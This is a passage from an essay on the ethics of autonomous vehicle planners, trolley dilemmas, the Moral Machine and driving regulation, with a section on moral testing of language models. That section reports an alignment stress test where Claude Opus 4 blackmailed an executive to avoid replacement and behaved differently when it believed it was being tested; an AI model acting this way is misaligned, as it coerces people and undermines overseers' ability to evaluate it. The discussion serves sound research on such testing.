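Leave path C aside for now. On total risk alone A wins. B costs 0.00075 more on that term and saves 0.0035 on equality, so B wins when

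0.0035 · w_E > 0.00075 · w_B

which means when w_E is more than about 0.21 of w_B. Anyone can see what the car does at that point: it adds 0.003 to the passenger's risk to take 0.0015 off the cyclist's. A person who thinks two units of a passenger's risk too high a price for one of a cyclist's can say so, and can name the weight they object to.

The worst-off term can reverse the result again. Suppose the cyclist faces a harm of 0.5 on both paths and nobody faces more than that on A, but B brings the car near a truck, so that its passenger has a 0.5 percent chance of a harm of 0.8 (the same risk of 0.004). If k is 10, the worst-off cost is about 0.001 for A and 0.107 for B. That difference is so much larger than the others that, with w_B and w_E both at 1, a w_M of 0.03 is enough to make the car choose A again. Geisslinger describes the exponent as an empirical factor that brings the term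 into the same range as the rest, but it also determines how much more severe harms count than milder ones. At 10, a harm of 0.8 weighs 110 times as much as one of 0.5. So even a formula written to make values explicit can contain a value judgment that looks like a scaling factor.

Path C shows a fault in the equality term. Compared with A, it quadruples the passenger's risk and leaves the cyclist's unchanged. With equal weights, the total-risk and equality terms add up to 0.0055 for C and 0.007 for A, so the car would choose C, although it is worse for one person and better for nobody. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is a standard objection to valuing equality for its own sake. For any number of road users, once w_E exceeds half of w_B, raising the risk of the safest person lowers the sum of these two terms. An engineer can find this fault by working through the formula by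 hand, and can find a simple fix the same way, which is to keep w_E below half of w_B or discard any path that is worse for someone and better for no one.

### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their ethical planner, with equal weights, through 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and some designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. The other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so the test left out the responsibility term. Almost all risks were close to zero under every planner, so they compared only the 100 highest for each group of road users. The ethical planner's car faced about as much risk as the selfish planner's, so levelling down evidently did not raise the car's own risk much. The risk to others was clearly lower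 than under the selfish planner, especially for pedestrians and cyclists.

These figures come from the same estimates that the planner minimises, so a planner that minimises everybody's risk should look better on them than one that minimises only its own. The simulated crashes are a more independent check, and they gave broadly the same results, except that the ethical and selfish planners did similar harm to pedestrians and cyclists. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes. As of February 2023, the planner had run only in simulation, but the Technical University of Munich, where the team worked, announced that it would test the planner on roads in a research vehicle called EDGAR (TUM, 2023).

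In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) object that the Munich planner assesses risk only from the car's perspective. Suppose a self-driving car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in. The car rates the manoeuvre as safe because its sensors have tracked the other vehicle throughout, but the other driver did not know the car was there. Tolksdorf and colleagues also say that the planner ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each party. That seems wrong, since its harm formula depends on mass and on whether a person is inside a vehicle. But they are right that the planner never accounts for how well others can predict the car.

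Their own planner can minimise any of three costs:

J_egoistic = (w / N) · Σ R(o → car)

J_altruistic = (w / N) · Σ R(car → o)

J_collective = (J_egoistic + J_altruistic) / 2

R(o → car) is the expected severity, for the car, of a collision with road user o, and R(car → o) is the expected severity for o, given how uncertain o is about the car's next move. The sums run over the N other road users and the moments in the planning horizon, and a factor changes the weight of later moments. The collective cost resembles the total-risk term in the Munich planner but has no terms for equality or the worst-off.

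Tolksdorf and colleagues ran 683 simulated scenarios seven times each: once with the egoistic cost, and three times each with the altruistic and collective costs, at different levels of uncertainty about the car. In one example at a T-junction, the egoistic car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the altruistic and collective cars waited. Switching from egoistic to collective raised the car's own risk cost by 7.5 to 8.7 percent and cut that of each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 percent. These percentages have different bases, so comparing them isn't enough to tell whether the exchange was worth making, but the collective planner's total risk cost was also equal to or lower than the egoistic planner's in every setting. The altruistic planner had the highest total. It put the car at much greater risk and protected the others little better than the collective planner did.

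The collective car was not always the more cautious one. In merging traffic, it accelerated into a narrow gap when others could predict it well and dropped back to take a wider one when they could not. However, 547 of the 683 scenarios were T-junctions, the other vehicles again did not react, and the researchers set the uncertainty levels by hand because models of what other drivers expect are still rudimentary.

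### When the principles conflict

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) objected to the Munich planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, published in the same journal as the planner. As Tolksdorf and colleagues summarise the objection, some of the planner's principles have been taken out of context, and in certain scenarios they may directly oppose each other. The worst-off term is a likely example of a principle taken out of context, because Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society and the life prospects of its least advantaged members, not about ranking manoeuvres by the worst injury that might result.

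The second problem appears in three cases in Geisslinger's dissertation. Each involves two people and a choice between two options.

| Option A | Option B | Principle that picks A | Principles that pick B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person has a 50% chance of harm 1.0, the other no risk | Both have a 50% chance of harm 0.6 | Total risk | Equality, worst-off |
| Both are certain to suffer harm 1.0 | One has a 10% chance of harm 0.1, the other no risk | Equality | Total risk, worst-off |
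| They are certain to suffer harms of 0.6 and 0.5 | Both have a 50% chance of harm 1.0 | Worst-off | Total risk, equality |

Geisslinger expects many people to prefer B in each case. He treats the conflicts between the principles as a reason to combine them, since any one of them alone leads to strange choices. This is a fair answer, and it works in the first two cases. In the third, equal weights still lead to A, whatever the value of k, and some people will think A is right.

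A weighted sum also assumes that a gain on one principle can make up for a loss on another. A person who thinks that nobody may be put at high risk just to lower the total will reject every set of weights. One alternative is a strict ranking. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, mention a planner that ranks road users and reduces their risks in order of priority. If such a ranking is applied strictly, it needs no weights, but the smallest difference in risk for someone at the top then outweighs any difference for those lower down.

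Explicit weights make it possible to measure the disagreement. The dissertation describes an online survey of nine questions, each a choice between two ways of distributing harm between two strangers. In one question, option A gives the first person an 80 percent chance of harm 0.6 and the second no risk. Option B gives the first a 70 percent chance of harm 0.4 and the second a 20 percent chance of harm 1.0. Both options have an average risk of 0.24. The gap between the two people's risks is 0.4 smaller in B, while the worst possible harm is 0.4 lower in A. Someone who chooses A therefore gives more weight to limiting the worst harm (w_M) than to equality (w_E).

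The weights must add up to 1, so all the possible combinations form a triangle, and each answer cuts off part of it. The part left after nine answers is the range of weights that fits the respondent. If nothing is left, the software finds the weights that come closest and reports how badly they fit. A poor fit means either that the person answered inconsistently or that they care about something the formula leaves out, such as whether the victim had agreed to the risk. The survey can thus separate people who want different weights from people who want a different formula. It cannot show which of them is right, and no fitting procedure can settle whose answers should count, because that is a question of authority.

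### Principles written in words

Li and Okhrin's own system keeps the idea of a written risk cost but moves it into training. A network learns to drive by maximising its expected reward J, on condition that its expected ethical cost D stays below a limit η. During training the software maximises

J − λ · (D − η)

and adjusts λ as it goes, raising it while the car exceeds the limit. People choose the limit, and the algorithm finds the price of risk that enforces it. The trained network then proposes a target position and speed directly, without scoring a set of paths against the formula each time. The stated value now reaches the road only through what the network has learned.

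General systems go further in the same direction, because no one multiplies their principles by numerical weights. Documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution state values mostly in sentences, which a trained model has to interpret either when it answers or earlier, when it rates answers for training.

A document might tell an agent to respect people's decisions about their own money and to warn them before serious financial harm. If a user asks it to put 5 percent of their savings into a single company's shares, the agent should probably just do it, and at 100 percent it should probably object. Its behaviour changes somewhere in between, much as the car switches from path A to path B when w_E passes 0.21 of w_B. The car's switching point can be calculated in two lines of arithmetic, but a tester has to look for the agent's by asking at 5 percent, 10 percent, 20 percent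 and so on, and may find that it moves when the request is worded differently. The point may also differ between two models given the same document, since the inherited leanings that Christian and colleagues found in reward models could well affect how a model interprets written principles too.

However, words can cover distinctions that a formula misses. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that a pedestrian who carelessly runs into the road differs from one who is fleeing for their life. Their planner gives both the same r because its calculation uses only where the person is and where the rules allow them to be. A written instruction can make an exception for the second pedestrian, and a language model that is told about the pursuer may well apply it, though we would need to test whether it does so reliably.

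The planner's formula depends on a trained model too. If the network that predicts other road users' paths underestimates how often cyclists swerve, cyclists get less protection than the weights are meant to give them. Geisslinger and colleagues warn that any bias in the risk model will also bias the ethical decision.

Their survey method could be applied to a language model with little change. A tester would offer the model pairs of options with stated probabilities and harms, turn each choice into an inequality, and check whether any set of weights satisfies them all. The tester could ask the same question in hundreds of wordings, which few human volunteers would tolerate, so inconsistency would be easier to detect than in people. The result would describe the model's choices in hypothetical cases where the probabilities and harms are given. In real tasks the model must estimate them, often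 with much less information than a car has.

The effect of revising the values is also easier to work out for the car than for the model. If an engineer doubles w_E, anyone with the formula and the estimated risks can recompute which path the car will take, but a developer who changes "should warn" to "must warn" can find out what has changed only by running the model again.

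## Rare dilemmas and everyday risk

In the Munich simulations, nearly all the risks were close to zero, and they arose in ordinary manoeuvres such as passing a cyclist. Public debate about the ethics of self-driving cars has mostly been about a much rarer event, an unavoidable crash in which the car chooses who is harmed.

### Why trolley cases took over

A human driver in the last second before a crash mostly reacts, and few people would blame her for swerving the wrong way. The people who build a self-driving car decide months earlier how it should respond. The philosopher Patrick Lin, whom Roff cites, argues that they bear more responsibility for a bad outcome because they have time to get it right. As early as 1996, Frances Kamm had imagined a self-driving ambulance whose programmers must decide beforehand whether it may run over pedestrians to get dying patients to hospital. Nyholm (2023),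 in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, dates the press's interest in these dilemmas to around 2015 and finds something like a hype cycle in the coverage. By 2019, the press was reporting that experts wanted trolley dilemmas kept out of policy.

Dilemmas probably also drew attention because they are convenient to study. A choice between two groups of victims fits in one picture and takes seconds to answer, unlike the question of how fast a car should pass a parked van near a school.

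The attention to rare dilemmas distracted from everyday risk. At the Paris motor show in 2016, an interviewer asked Christoph von Hugo of Mercedes how the company's self-driving cars would handle such a dilemma, and he said they would put the people in the car first. After an outcry he withdrew the remark, and Mercedes said it had not decided. The public learned nothing from the episode about how much room a self-driving Mercedes would leave a cyclist. In the Tempe crash two years later, braking earlier would have helped the woman without sacrificing anyone else, so the crash did not resemble a trolley case.

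### The Moral Machine

The best-known product of this period is the Moral Machine, an online game in several languages by a team of psychologists and behavioural economists. Each screen showed cartoons of two possible outcomes of an unavoidable crash involving a self-driving car, and the player chose the one they preferred. Players chose between people and pets, passengers and pedestrians, more lives and fewer, men and women, the young and the old, the fit and the less fit, people of high and low status, and people crossing legally and jaywalkers. The game also tested whether players preferred the car to stay on course or swerve. Some of the characters were doctors, criminals or pregnant women.

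Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in *Nature* in 2018, after collecting nearly 40 million decisions. As LaCroix summarises them, players around the world tended to spare humans over animals, many people over few, and the young over the old. Countries differed in how strongly players favoured the young, and in whether they were more willing to sacrifice someone who was breaking a traffic law. In related surveys, the same group found that people want other people's cars to minimise total harm but their own car to protect its occupants.

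The players were volunteers with easy internet access, so the results over-represent people like them. Forty million answers make the averages very precise for those who played, but more volunteers of the same kind would not bring the averages closer to the views of everyone else. The design also limits what the answers mean. Players who thought fitness should make no difference still had to pick one of two outcomes, and the scenarios gave the car information, such as who was a doctor, that no camera or lidar can detect.

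The team gave a moral reason for running the survey. If self-driving cars become much safer than human drivers, people will benefit only if they use them, and they may refuse cars that crash in ways they find unacceptable. On this view, ethicists could all agree on a solution and the public could still reject it. John Harris, one of the critics Nyholm discusses, replies that a society should settle matters of life and death through slow legal and moral deliberation, not gut reactions to cartoons. Both may be right, since knowing what the public will reject is useful even to people who think a survey should not decide the policy.

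### The case for ordinary traffic

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich worked with engineers at Stanford's Center for Automotive Research. He expected them to discuss whose life a car should save, but they spent their meetings on how it should approach a crosswalk. In the World Economic Forum's *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars*, he argues that the crosswalk question is harder. Any car moving faster than walking pace may be unable to avoid a child who runs out at the last moment, yet nobody would accept a car limited to walking pace.

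A short calculation shows how much the choice of speed settles. A car travelling at speed v, with a reaction time t and a braking deceleration a, stops in

d = v·t + v² / 2a

A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 9 metres to stop from 30 km/h and about 21 metres from 50 km/h. If a child runs out 10 metres ahead, the slower car stops just in time and the faster one hits the child at about 44 km/h. Whoever chose the approach speed determined whether the car would hit the child, and the same choice applies at every crosswalk the car approaches.

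Himmelreich also points out that an engineer's choice affects a whole fleet, while a driver's habits affect one car. As he puts it, "Algorithms become policy." Copying human drivers would not avoid the problem. He cites researchers in Portland who found that twice as many cars passed black pedestrians waiting to cross as passed white ones, and that the black pedestrians waited a third longer. A network trained on those drivers could learn the same habit without ever encountering a dilemma.

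Himmelreich also doubts that a car in a real emergency could choose at all, because a car going too fast to avoid a crash has no time for a meaningful choice. Rebecca Davnall argues that when a working car finds someone within its braking distance, braking hard is always safer than swerving. Geoff Keeling has the best reply to both. He compares trolley cases to the ideal gas law, which is useful even though it describes no actual gas exactly. The cases are meant to show what we care about, and how often they happen doesn't matter for that. Answering Himmelreich's own question seems to require such cases, because anyone weighing a few minutes of a passenger's time against the risk to a child must have some view on what people may impose on one another.

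Roff objects that a car does not decide the way the bystander at the switch does, making a single choice and knowing what will follow. To teach a car a response to a trolley case, engineers would have to stage the case hundreds or thousands of times. One research team let a drone crash more than 11,500 times while it learned to navigate, and nobody would gather data on pedestrians that way. Training in simulation would avoid that harm, but someone would still have to specify the right answer, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

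Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, reply that a thought experiment can include uncertainty. The switch might work only 80 percent of the time, or the law might hold the person who pulls it liable. Geisslinger's survey of nine risky choices, described in the previous section, shows that researchers can do this in practice. It is much harder to restore the sequence leading up to the crash, because if a case includes the ten seconds beforehand, the car could usually have slowed down.

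### Survey answers and moral facts

LaCroix objects to what researchers do with the answers. In machine learning, a benchmark is a dataset together with a measure of performance on it, such as a set of labelled photographs and the share that a program labels correctly. If the Moral Machine supplies the dataset, a car scores well by choosing what most players chose, whether or not their opinions are correct.

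Philosophers designed trolley cases to find out what explains people's moral reactions, by changing one detail at a time until the reactions change. Most of Foot's readers already had firm views on abortion, and trolley cases let her examine the same moral distinction without provoking those views. Comparing cases this way supports the claim that if you react differently to two cases, a particular distinction would explain why. LaCroix concludes that treating dilemmas as tests is a category mistake, because dilemmas are designed to have no right answer.

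Someone who thinks there are no moral facts could answer that agreement with the public is all that is left to measure. LaCroix grants this, but complains that researchers often present a measure of social acceptance as a measure of ethics. In 2025, LaCroix and Luccioni added the worry that a company whose car does well on such a test could advertise it as more ethical than a competitor's. They argue that a benchmark for ethics is impossible because it would presuppose a contested theory about the nature of morality. They would rather ask how well a system matches certain values, which at least raises the question of whose values they are.

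"Impossible" seems too strong, because some of the Moral Machine's comparisons are hardly dilemmas. Most people think a car should hit a cat rather than a child, whatever they believe about moral facts, and it would be useful to find a car that did the reverse. Knox and colleagues relied on a similarly easy judgement when they compared a parked car with a crashed one. Easy cases can reveal that a system is bad, but passing them doesn't prove that it is good. A company that advertised a high score as proof of ethics would therefore be open to the complaint that LaCroix and Luccioni make.

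### What the cases are still good for

Several philosophers defend a smaller role for trolley cases. Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White draw on the early papers by Foot and Thomson to distinguish people involved in a dangerous situation from people who are not, such as someone sitting outside a café when two cars are about to collide. Kamm and Antti Kauppinen learn from what the classic cases leave out. Everyone on the tracks is equally innocent, but in traffic one person's recklessness may have caused the danger. Both think it can then be fair for that person to bear more of the risk. The Munich planner includes a term for this, the responsibility value r.

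In 2016 Nyholm and Jilles Smids wrote one of the first sceptical papers on the comparison. Nyholm now holds that it is bound to be useful, either because it supplies relevant principles or because listing the differences (risk, legal responsibility, who caused the danger) shows what matters in real crashes. He recommends it as one method among several. This is hard to dispute, partly because the claim is so modest. We can learn something from almost any comparison that fails, and the critics objected to how much of the debate this one took up.

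Norbert Paulo, one of the two critics of the Munich planner, makes a stronger claim for the cases in *The Trolley Problem in the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). He argues that they count against moral principles that cannot account for them, even when those principles are applied to traffic situations that look nothing like a trolley case. His argument works only if our reactions to the cases are reliable. Most people object to pushing the large man off the bridge, yet the psychologist Joshua Greene found that a majority accept dropping him onto the track through a trapdoor worked by a switch. It is hard to see why a trapdoor should make killing him more acceptable. If reactions to trolleys depend on details like this, reactions to crashing cars probably do too, and it would be safer to start from general principles, such as the principle that people in cars should not shift danger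 onto people outside them. Someone could object that we derived those principles from cases too, though presumably from a much wider range of them.

Basl and Behrends think that both optimists and pessimists have looked for the lesson in the wrong place. They imagine two programmers arguing over a self-driving car's training data. One wants to use only everyday driving, since the car will hardly ever face an unavoidable crash. The other wants half the data to show such crashes, because the car must handle them correctly. The first replies that this could make the car worse at everyday driving and so more likely to crash.

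Suppose both programmers conclude from a trolley case that they should save as many lives as possible. They may then have to leave the crashes out of training, even if the resulting car, on rare occasions, swerves into five people instead of one. The principle from the trolley case applies to the design decision, which covers everything the car will do, and in this example following it means building a car that gets the trolley case wrong.

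The argument holds only if the two kinds of training conflict. In a car with a separate checking layer, like Waymo's, engineers might avoid that conflict by adding a rule for emergencies without retraining the rest of the system.

### Frequency and stakes

Some invented numbers make the programmers' disagreement concrete. Take 1,000 crashes that each injure one person, and suppose that one of them offers a real choice between victims, where choosing well spares one casualty. The benefit of an improvement is

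N · f · s

where N is the number of crashes, f the share of them that the improvement affects, and s the number of casualties it spares in each.

| Improvement | f | s | Casualties spared per 1,000 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing well between victims | 0.1% | 1 | 1 |
| Preventing 1% of all crashes | 1% | 1 | 10 |
| Choosing well when the rare case is a catastrophe | 0.1% | 200 | 200 |

In the first two rows, better everyday driving prevents ten times as many casualties as solving the dilemma. If training for the dilemma made ordinary crashes even 0.1 percent more common, the extra casualty would cancel the gain. In many of the Moral Machine's scenarios, the choice doesn't change the number of victims, only whether the victim is fit or unfit, a man or a woman.

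The ranking reverses in the third row, where the rare case is a choice between hitting a parked car and hitting a fuel tanker in a crowded tunnel. The event is as rare as before, but choosing correctly matters twenty times as much as preventing 1 percent of crashes. With these numbers, the ranking changes once the right choice prevents more than ten casualties.

Nobody knows f for real catastrophes. Suppose a catastrophe would cause 2,000 casualties and happens somewhere between once in a million crashes and once in 10,000. Preventing it would spare between 2 and 200 casualties per 1,000 crashes, which is anywhere from a fifth of the everyday improvement to twenty times as much. Statistics on ordinary crashes don't narrow this range, because the catastrophe may never have happened.

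### Rare cases without a dilemma

Everyone would choose the parked car in the tunnel example, so it poses little moral difficulty. It is an edge case, a rare situation that a system handles badly because nobody designed or trained the system for it. In 2016 a Tesla driving on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a white truck, and the man in the Tesla died. It was clear what the car should have done, but its sensors had not properly distinguished the truck from the bright sky.

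Critics of trolley cases often cite their rarity, which is not enough reason to dismiss them, because the same reasoning would dismiss the white truck. A better objection is that trolley cases are rare, their outcomes often differ little, and people disagree about which outcome is better, so engineers have no agreed answer to train towards. An edge case can be just as rare even when the outcomes differ greatly and people agree on which is better.

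LaCroix and Luccioni call this the long-tail problem. A chess program that meets an unfamiliar position can at worst lose the game, but a system acting in the world can hurt someone. They consider the usual remedies brittle, such as having a model decline to answer when its confidence is low. Ordinary testing can also miss rare failures. If a failure has probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives p ≈ 3/n. To be 95 percent confident that a failure occurs less than once in 100,000 situations, a tester therefore needs about 300,000 trials without one, and the trials must resemble real use. Passing a small test is thus weak evidence that a system has no rare failures, though a test that finds a failure is still informative. This conclusion is narrower than that of LaCroix and Luccioni, who treat the long tail as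 another reason why ethics benchmarks are impossible.

### Trolley questions for language models

In *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2024) put the Moral Machine's questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2, all now several generations old. The models broadly shared the human preference for saving people over pets and for saving more lives, though PaLM 2 and Llama 2 differed in some cases. Their preferences also tended to be more extreme, so where human players leaned one way, a model might choose that way nearly every time.

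Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, translated such dilemmas into more than 100 languages and gave them to 19 models. The models' agreement with human answers varied considerably by language. Both studies measure agreement with survey answers, so LaCroix's objection applies fully if anyone treats the results as a measure of how ethical a model is.

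The wording of a question can also affect a model's moral advice. In *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did, and that most models also leaned towards answering "no", which the human participants did not. A model that leans towards "no" may advise against reporting a colleague when the user asks "Should I report him?" and in favour of it when the user asks "Should I keep quiet?" Cheung and colleagues compared models before and after the fine-tuning that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this stage was the likely source of both biases. Presumably no developer wanted the lean towards "no", so it is another implicit value.

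A tester can separate this bias from a real preference by asking each question twice, with the meanings of "yes" and "no" swapped. Suppose a model favours reporting the colleague 30 percent of the time when "yes" means reporting him and 70 percent of the time when "no" does. If the bias is equally strong in both wordings, the average, 50 percent, estimates the preference, and half the difference, 20 points, estimates the bias. A tester who used only the first wording would conclude that the model was against reporting colleagues, when it had no preference.

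None of the three studies tested a model carrying out a task, so they offer little evidence about what an agent would do with somebody's email or money. LaCroix and Luccioni note that even people's answers to dilemmas on a questionnaire may differ a good deal from their behaviour. But giving advice is a large part of what a chatbot does, whereas a car never has to give its opinion on a trolley case. Cheung and colleagues also used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. A model's answer to one of these is close to conduct, because a user might act on it, but a user has no such use for its view on whether a driverless car should spare three grandfathers or four toddlers.

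### Contrived tests in alignment research

Alignment researchers also study situations that rarely arise. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers as email agents in fictional companies. In one scenario, the model reads emails showing that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs. Anthropic acknowledged that it had deliberately closed off other options, so the models had to either fail or cause harm. At the time, it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

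The blackmail experiment, like the Moral Machine, allows only two outcomes, but it has a different purpose. The Moral Machine recorded which victim people prefer, a question with no agreed answer. The experiment tests whether an email agent will blackmail an executive, which nearly everyone agrees it should not do. That makes it more like a crash test, in which engineers deliberately drive a car into a wall, although few owners ever will.

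A behaviour that appears once in a million tasks would probably not show up in 10,000 ordinary trials, but it would happen about 100 times a day in a system that handled 100 million tasks a day. If even one occurrence could cause a catastrophe, developers have to create test situations that are most likely to produce the behaviour, rather than wait for it to turn up in normal use.

Such a test supplies only half of the number that matters, though. The rate of harm in use is

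P(situation) × P(harm | situation)

and a contrived scenario estimates the second factor. The 96 percent is no guide to how often a real agent will find itself threatened with replacement and holding a secret. Even the second factor may be wrong if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In a version where Claude Opus 4 first considered whether the situation was real, it resorted to blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it said that it was, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it said it was being tested.

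The first factor has to come from records of ordinary use. Those records could also reveal small, frequent harms that a scenario about blackmail would never show, such as slightly overconfident medical advice given to a million people.

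## Who has the authority to set the standard

Researchers can use the Munich survey to find the weights that fit a person's answers, but somebody must still decide whose answers count. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, considers this problem for AI in general. People disagree about morality and will probably continue to. A company that believed it had found the correct moral theory could not prove this to everyone else. If it built the theory into its machines anyway, it would impose its view on people who reasonably reject it. Gabriel concludes that the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair.

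Such principles might come from an overlap between moral traditions, as with basic human rights, which people support for different reasons. They might be the principles people would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, without knowing their own position in society. Or a fair procedure might combine people's actual views through voting or discussion. These methods can give different answers. Behind the veil, a person might want cars to spare the young, since everyone is young before they are old and dying young means losing more years of life. Someone who starts from human rights may insist that every life counts equally, regardless of age.

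Gabriel's argument also suggests a test for procedures, though he doesn't put it in these terms. People who dislike the result should be able to see why it deserves their acceptance, and they should have some way to get it changed. Driving has tried four procedures:

| Procedure | Who takes part | What comes out | What binds | Who can revise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer alone | Its engineers and managers | Weights, rules and training data, mostly unpublished | General product and traffic law | The company, by software update |
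| Aggregated votes | Anyone who plays an online game | A statistical model of preferences | Nothing | Whoever runs the model |
| An expert commission | People a government appoints | Published recommendations | Nothing, unless a legislature adopts them | A later commission or legislature |
| Statute with consultation | Parliament, ministers, organisations, members of the public | Published principles and a test for approval | The law, through permission to operate | Ministers, subject to Parliament |

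### Companies and permits

American federal law leaves most of the choice to the manufacturer. Carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards that mostly concern equipment, such as brakes and lights. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does not approve driving software before it goes on the road. The agency can investigate defects and order recalls, and since 2021 it has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving.

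Waymo's trouble with roadworks shows how a priority can be discovered under this system. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove between the cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company paused freeway rides and then recalled all 3,871 cars in its fleet. According to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), the recall filing gave two explanations, which might both be true: the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, or they were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". If the second is true, that priority is another implicit value. Presumably nobody at Waymo had decided that avoiding other hazards mattered more than staying out of a lane where people were working.

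Unlike federal law, California law requires a company to hold a permit to run driverless cars. Rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in April 2026 let it restrict part of a fleet's operations, and let police cite a company for its cars' traffic violations. In November, three Waymos entered a closure on Highway 101, and another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. The department then barred driverless Waymos from every freeway in the state until the company shows that it has corrected the problem, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The department named behaviour it would not accept, but did not tell Waymo what to change or how to weigh one hazard against another.

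### Counting votes

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018), Noothigattu and colleagues used the answers of 1.3 million Moral Machine players to build a program that could choose on a car's behalf. For each player, the program estimates a list of weights β, one for each feature of an outcome, such as how many children survive. If x and y list the features of two outcomes, the estimated probability that the player prefers x is

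Φ(β · (x − y))

where Φ turns any number into a probability: 50 percent at zero, more above it, less below. The program averages all the players' weights and picks the outcome that scores highest on the average. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that a whole family of standard voting rules would pick the same winner from this averaged model.

Averaging the players' preferences can overrule the majority. Suppose there are three players and two outcomes, A and B. Two players lean slightly towards A, with scores of 0.2, so the model expects each to choose A 58 percent of the time. The third strongly prefers B, with a score of −1, and is expected to choose A only 16 percent of the time. The average is −0.2, so the car picks B, although two of the three players lean towards A. People who answer consistently have more influence because their scores are further from zero. The players never agreed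 to this rule, though it might be a good one if consistency is a sign of conviction.

In *The Dark Side of the 'Moral Machine'* (2021), the philosopher Hubert Etienne warned against using the game's data to settle the law or ethics of self-driving cars. He called it a fallacy to think that methods for combining preferences can produce ethical decisions. That general claim is open to doubt, since legislatures combine preferences too. But legislators hear objections, give reasons, can change their minds, and have to face the people who live under the result. The game's players do none of this, and may not suspect that anyone will treat their taps as votes. Players who are outvoted also have nobody to appeal to. The system gives everyone who plays a voice, which counts in its favour, but it fails the rest of the test.

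### Expert commissions

Germany's transport ministry instead appointed a 14-member ethics commission under Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge. Lawyers, philosophers, engineers and a Catholic bishop sat on it alongside executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Its 2017 report, *Automated and Connected Driving*, contains twenty rules. Under one of them, a car in an unavoidable accident may not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. Programming a car in a general way to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, but the car may not sacrifice people who had no part in creating the risk.

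The ban on using age contradicts the preference of most Moral Machine players, who wanted to spare the young. The commission could defend the ban by arguing that the state should not rank its citizens' lives, a reason that an eighty-year-old and a twenty-year-old might both accept. The eighty-year-old would have no such reason to accept a rule based only on a vote count. But nobody had elected the commissioners, and two worked for companies that would have to follow the rules. The ban got its authority from the German parliament, which put a version of it into the Road Traffic Act in 2021. A driverless car must now put human life first and, if it cannot avoid endangering somebody, must not weigh people by personal characteristics.

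The European Commission's expert group followed in 2020 with *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, which makes twenty non-binding recommendations on safety, privacy, fairness, explainability and responsibility. It treats dilemmas largely as a matter of how risk is distributed among road users. The Munich planner put this advice into a formula. The group's chairman, Jean-François Bonnefon, had helped create the Moral Machine, and another member, Nick Reed, later co-wrote the British government's public research on safety standards. Because the same few specialists can take part in several supposedly separate procedures, agreement between those procedures is weaker evidence than it looks.

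### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain has gone furthest in writing a procedure into law. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary may authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself legally and to an acceptably safe standard. In deciding what is acceptable, the minister must have "particular regard" to a statement of safety principles. The Act's section on the statement, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the minister to aim for vehicles whose safety is "equivalent to, or higher than" that of careful and competent human drivers, and for better road safety in Britain than there would be without the vehicles.

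The minister must consult groups that represent the industry, road users and road safety, and the statement takes effect only if both Houses of Parliament approve it. Later revisions don't need this approval, but either House can object within 40 days. The minister cannot authorise any vehicle until a statement is in force. Each authorised vehicle must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", a body named on a public register. This body is responsible for how the vehicle drives and faces sanctions if it breaks the rules.

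The Department for Transport's consultation document, *Automated vehicles* (2026), recounts the history of the phrase "careful and competent". The Law Commissions, the official bodies that advise on law reform, had offered three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or anything safer than the average driver. Everyone they consulted wanted self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but agreed on nothing more specific. The Commissions recommended that a minister set the standard. The government of the day then proposed the competent and careful driver, which 56 percent of respondents supported and 39 percent opposed.

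In the summer of 2025, the department asked for evidence on what the phrase should mean. Its summary of responses, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), reports 80 replies, 65 of them from organisations. Safety and road-user groups sent 11, insurers 9, developers and manufacturers 7 and trade bodies another 7. Calls for evidence draw replies from those with the time and habit of answering them, and no disability group or university replied to this one, although it asked how the cars might affect people with protected characteristics, such as disability or age. Several respondents feared that a car's software might not recognise a wheelchair user or a guide dog.

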